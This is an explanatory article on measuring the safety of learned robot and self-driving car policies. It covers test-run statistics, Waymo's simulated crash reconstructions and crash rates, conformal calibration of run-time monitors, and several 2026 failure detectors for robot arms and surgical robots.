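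Simulators can overestimate how well a policy will work, particularly when the task involves contact. Ahmed and Begum built their simulator from about 100 photographs of the workspace, which gave realistic camera views but only a simple model of how objects move. The simulator had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a policy breaks a limit with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

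p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A policy that completes 300 test runs without a violation could still have a violation rate of almost 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation, or about 47,000 if one occurs.

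A policy that meets the target can still fail such a test. If its true violation rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a violation. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. To pass reliably, designers need either a policy much safer than the target or a much longer test that allows a few violations. A fleet making 1,000 trips a day would complete 30,000 in a month, but a software change during that month would strictly mean restarting the test, because the earlier trips tested a different policy.

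#### Dependent runs

Repeating a test in the same situation usually adds less information than testing in a new one. Suppose testers run 30 scenes ten times each and see no failures. If the scene alone determines whether the policy fails, the 300 runs amount to only 30 independent tests, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. Real tests usually fall somewhere between these two cases. Similarly, a fleet's thousands of trips in one city during one dry month provide very little evidence about driving on ice.

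Testing several versions of a policy and keeping the one that had no violations also weakens the result. A policy with a 1% violation rate has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test. If designers test 20 such versions in independent runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. They can avoid this by choosing a version first and then testing it on new runs.

#### Chosen scenarios

Testers often stage dangerous situations because ordinary runs contain so few. Suppose a car handles 300 staged cut-ins without a collision. The 95% upper bound on its collision rate in cut-ins like these is then about 1%. If a real car meets one such cut-in every 1,000 trips, they cause at most about one collision in 100,000 trips. Establishing the same bound from ordinary driving would take around 300,000 trips without a cut-in collision.

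This calculation needs a good estimate of how often cut-ins happen, and the staged cut-ins must be typical of real ones. It also covers only cut-ins. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe Waymo's programme of staged conflicts in *Collision Avoidance Testing* and acknowledge that dangerous situations could arise in a potentially infinite number of scenarios. Passing a long list of scenarios therefore does not give an overall rate of harm unless somebody also estimates how often the situations left off the list occur.

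### Waymo's reconstructed collisions

Waymo has used chosen scenarios to compare its car with NIEON, the company's model of a driver who is always attentive. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) put both into simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users. All four researchers worked for Waymo, so the company tested its own system with its own simulator and benchmark. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would simulate them or why. The paper appeared in April 2026, but Waymo's full text carries a 2022 copyright notice, so the software tested was probably several years old.

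The study worked as follows:

1. The researchers requested records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They had enough material to reconstruct 91.
2. They excluded roads where the car did not operate, such as those with a speed limit above 45 mph, and replaced only cars and other light vehicles. This left 72 crashes with 91 roles to test. In 52 the road user had done something surprising, and in 39 the road user had to respond to someone else.
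3. They replaced one road user at a time with Waymo's software, which approached the scene in its normal way.
4. If the software had to brake or swerve hard, they simulated the conflict again with NIEON taking over from the moment the conflict began.

Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes in the first group by not making the original mistake. Of the other 39, it avoided 20 without an emergency manoeuvre, and in three another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. The remaining 16 were used to compare the software with NIEON. The software avoided 12 of them (75%) and NIEON 10 (62.5%). Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%.

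In all six conflicts where NIEON crashed, another vehicle was turning left across its path. Waymo's software crashed in four of the six, but its risk of serious injury was lower in all six, mainly because it responded sooner. In three of the six, NIEON had not started to brake or swerve before the impact.

The sample is only 16 conflicts, and the software avoided just two more crashes than the attentive driver. If the conflicts were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the software's success rate would run from about 48% to 93%. The study is reasonable evidence that the software responded to this kind of crash at least as well as an attentive driver, but it can't establish how large any advantage is.

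#### What collision avoidance leaves out

The comparison starts only after a conflict has begun. Until then NIEON has the same speed and position as Waymo's car, so NIEON's result also depends on how carefully the car was driving beforehand. In one case NIEON's crash was slightly worse than the real one because Waymo's car had been driving at the speed limit and the original driver a little below it.

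A car that repeatedly got into conflicts and escaped them could therefore do well against NIEON. This omission is serious because, among the crashes in which the car had to respond, ordinary careful driving prevented 20 and emergency manoeuvres prevented 12. Scanlon and colleagues point out that a second reference model, for avoiding conflicts, would fill the gap. Waymo's newer Reference Driver is meant to do this.

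The crashes also came from human drivers, so they contain none of the mistakes that only an automated car would make. The researchers did not simulate faults in individual parts of the system, and the reconstructions left out most of the surrounding traffic, which a swerving car might have hit.

#### Crash rates on real roads

Crash rates from real driving include all of these things. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance, a difference far too large to be chance. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions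 de miles parcourus* (2026) reports the company's own estimate that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been.

This is good evidence that the cars cause less harm than average drivers. But a car could be safer than the average driver and still crash where an attentive driver would not. The simulated conflicts test for this in a few situations. A regulator who requires a "competent and careful" driver needs both kinds of evidence.

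### How a run-time monitor works

Testing cannot cover everything a policy will meet, so designers may also watch it in use. A run-time monitor built from expert behaviour usually has four parts:

1. **Encode the expert runs.** A neural network turns each camera image, sometimes with the machine's position and commands, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Similar situations get similar numbers.
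2. **Score new behaviour.** While the policy runs, the monitor calculates how far the current situation is from the expert's, or how badly a model trained on the expert predicts it.
3. **Set a threshold.** Engineers run the monitor on successful runs that they did not use in step 1, and choose a score that such runs rarely exceed.
4. **Respond.** Above the threshold, the monitor stops the machine, calls a person, hands over to a trusted controller or changes the action.

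#### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* is a way of doing step 3 that limits false alarms without assuming the scores follow a particular distribution. Suppose engineers have 19 successful runs. They note the highest score in each run and set the alarm to sound when a new score exceeds the largest of the 19.

The guarantee requires the next successful run to be *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, which means that all orderings of the 20 runs are equally likely. Each run then has the same chance of having the highest score. The new run exceeds the other 19 at most one time in 20, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. In general, with N runs and an accepted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

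⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting up from the lowest and rounding up to a whole number. A 1% rate needs at least 99 runs.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that engineers might have collected. A particular set may contain only unusually smooth runs, which would set the threshold too low. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

Leaving out the small correction in the formula can matter too. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets a threshold that varies during a task, but it uses the uncorrected quantile of the calibration scores, so it treats its error level as approximate. With 20 runs, the uncorrected 95% quantile could be the 19th-lowest score, which a new run would exceed 2 times in 21 (9.5%). The corrected threshold is the 20th-lowest score, which lowers that rate to 4.8%.

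Exchangeability is easy to lose, because new lighting, a different operator, a worn tool or an updated policy can change the scores. The engineers then need new calibration runs.

The guarantee also does not limit how many failures the monitor misses, because calibration uses no failed runs. A monitor that gave every run a random score would meet the 5% limit and miss 95% of failures. Measuring how many failures a monitor catches requires testing it on actual failures.

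### Four monitors from 2026

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes FIDeL, a monitor for robots doing household and factory tasks. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes FoMo-FD, a failure detector for surgical robots. Ahmed and Begum's TAIL-Safe both monitors a robot arm and corrects it. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a *latent barrier*, which steers a robot back towards the expert's embeddings. The idea comes from *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025).

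| Monitor | What it scores | Response | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDeL | Difference from the expert's view at the most similar moment | Alarm, after a second check | Flagged 85.8% of observations with a failure and passed 74.8% of the others |
| FoMo-FD | Whether the view follows from recent views and commands | Alarm | With the wrist camera, detected 95.6% of failed runs, with 2.5% false alarms |
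| TAIL-Safe | Whether the target will stay visible, recognisable and graspable | Corrected action | Raised task success from 20–25% to 100% |
| Latent barrier | Distance from the nearest expert embedding | Steering back towards the expert | Raised task success from 25.0% to 91.3% |

These results are not comparable because the tasks differ, FIDeL's figures count single observations while FoMo-FD's count whole runs, and the last two results measure task success.

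#### FIDeL

FIDeL divides each camera image into patches and stores the average and spread of the experts' embeddings for every patch at every moment of the task. It scores a new image by the least work needed to match the image's patches to the stored ones, as in the Wasserstein distance. It compares the image with every stored moment and keeps the lowest score, so a robot that is merely slower than the expert does not trigger an alarm. Conformal calibration sets a threshold for each patch at each moment, and FIDeL flags the image if too many patches exceed their thresholds.

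Rolland and colleagues recorded ten tasks for their tests, including making coffee, sorting screws and soldering. One measure was the chance that an abnormal image scores higher than a normal one; random guessing would give 50%. FIDeL reached 70.5% on this dataset, and the next best method reached 65.2%. When a learned policy carried out a soldering task, the figures were 86.7% and 82.6%.

#### Surgical robots

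FoMo-FD looks for movements that don't fit the commands, rather than single images that look odd. It learns what the following camera view should look like in a successful run, given four recent views and the next four commands. A needle that slips out of the gripper may look normal in every image, but its movement no longer fits the commands.

Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated tasks and two on a real surgical robot with synthetic tissue. They calibrated it with 19 successful runs per task, as in the example above, then tried it on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it detected 306 of the failures and raised two false alarms. With a fixed camera, it raised no false alarms but detected only 46.2% of the failures. Both thresholds had the same 5% guarantee, so no one could have told from the guarantee that the fixed-camera monitor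 would miss more than half of the failures.

The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for example by moving tissue or opening the gripper. The wrist monitor caught 98.7% of these but 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally. The lower figure is probably the better guide to real use. One operator gave all the demonstrations, so the results may not hold for other surgeons.

On average the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That may be soon enough to stop a slow instrument, but a car at 50 km/h would travel nearly 14 metres in that time.

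#### TAIL-Safe

TAIL-Safe, unlike the first two, learns from failures. Ahmed and Begum ran each policy about 500 times in their simulator with deliberate disturbances, and roughly 40% of the runs failed. They trained a network to estimate the lowest safety score later in the run if the robot takes a given action now. When the estimate is negative, the program changes the action in small steps until it no longer is. If ten attempts fail, the program stops the robot.

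All 200 simulated runs and all 50 real runs of each task succeeded with this correction. Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The result applies to the disturbances in the tests, and Ahmed and Begum report that the estimates become unreliable when objects move by more than 5 centimetres or 30 degrees. Some of the published rates without the correction can only be approximate, because they are impossible for the stated numbers of runs, such as 25.0% of 50.

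In earlier work with Akash, Ahmed and colleagues defined the safe region for a sweet-sorting robot as the positions from which it could see and recognise its target. Keeping the robot inside this region raised its success rate from 42% to 84% in the hardest test. Their "execution guarantee" means that the policy reaches its own best success rate, which was well below 100% on the real robot. The guarantee also assumes that nothing new blocks the robot's view of the target.

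#### Latent barriers

Son and colleagues' robot moves objects in a space it shares with people. Sensors on the arm detect anything that comes close, and a conventional controller moves the arm out of the way. This takes the robot to positions that no demonstration covers, where the learned policy often gets stuck. When the distance from the nearest expert embedding exceeds a threshold, the program uses a model of the robot's movements to choose actions that lead back to familiar positions.

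The training data for that model made a large difference. With recordings of partly trained policies, the robot completed 63.8% of tasks after avoiding an obstacle. With recordings of real avoidance movements, in which a person helped the robot resume when it got stuck, it completed 91.3%. Each figure comes from 80 trials, ten from each of only eight positions, so the trials were not independent.

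The latent barrier marks where the policy's experience ends. Unlike a barrier function in the earlier sense, it does not limit how fast a machine may approach danger. Son and colleagues' system relies on its distance sensors and avoidance controller to prevent collisions.

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

Many unusual events are harmless. Rolland and colleagues' examples include a fly landing on the table and somebody walking past in the background, while dropping the soldering iron is a real failure. FIDeL therefore gives each flagged image, the expert's view, a description of the task and a map of the suspicious area to a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and text. The model assesses whether the oddity threatens the task. This step removed many false alarms, but it also filtered out a few real failures. Even with the filter, FIDeL flagged about a quarter of the observations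 in which nothing had failed.

False alarms outnumber real ones when failures are rare. If one run in 1,000 fails, a monitor with FoMo-FD's wrist-camera detection and false-alarm rates would detect about 96 of the 100 failures in 100,000 runs and raise about 2,500 false alarms. Only about 4% of its alarms would be real, and people who have to respond to every alarm may stop paying attention.

A safe action sometimes differs from anything in the demonstrations. When Son and colleagues' robot moves aside for a person, it leaves the region that the demonstrations cover, and a monitor that treated this as a failure would flag the movement that prevents the collision. Stopping whenever something comes near can also fail. In one of their tests, a robot programmed to do this stood still until time ran out because the obstacle never moved far enough away.

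A policy can also fail in situations that resemble the demonstrations. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of a policy and used disagreement between them as a warning sign. Disagreement predicted failure barely better than guessing, because when the policy failed in familiar conditions, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. In one of Son and colleagues' runs without steering, the distance from the expert eventually fell below the threshold, but the robot still did not complete the task. FIDeL has difficulty detecting errors of order, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence, because every image may match something the expert did.

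*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes two other monitors. One checks whether a policy keeps changing its plans, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. The second could detect a robot that repeats a normal movement without making progress, which the first could miss.

#### The experts' habitual errors

A monitor that learns from experts also learns to accept their mistakes, and conformal calibration makes this unavoidable for common ones. Suppose a share h of the successful runs contains some error, such as rolling through a stop sign, and the monitor raises an alarm on at most a share α of all successful runs. Even if every one of those alarms is for the error, then

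share of runs with the error that trigger an alarm ≤ α/h.

If 40% of the runs contain a rolling stop and α is 5%, the monitor can flag at most 12.5% of the runs with rolling stops. If 99.5% contain one, the maximum is about 5%. A better neural network or more calibration runs would not change this, because an alarm that sounded for most rolling stops would break the limit on false alarms.

The monitor can also miss rare errors. If an error occurs in 5% of runs, there is a 62% chance that at least one of 19 calibration runs contains it. When the alarm threshold is set above the largest calibration score, that single run may raise it enough for the monitor to accept the same error later.

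Engineers can reduce the problem by checking the calibration runs for safety as well as success and removing those that break a known rule. Future runs with the error are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the monitor can flag them. But their scores may still be low if the error was common in the data used for encoding. A separate check for the rule is more reliable. For example, a few lines of code can test whether a car's speed reached zero at the stop line. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest dedicated checks for simple faults such as a frozen camera.
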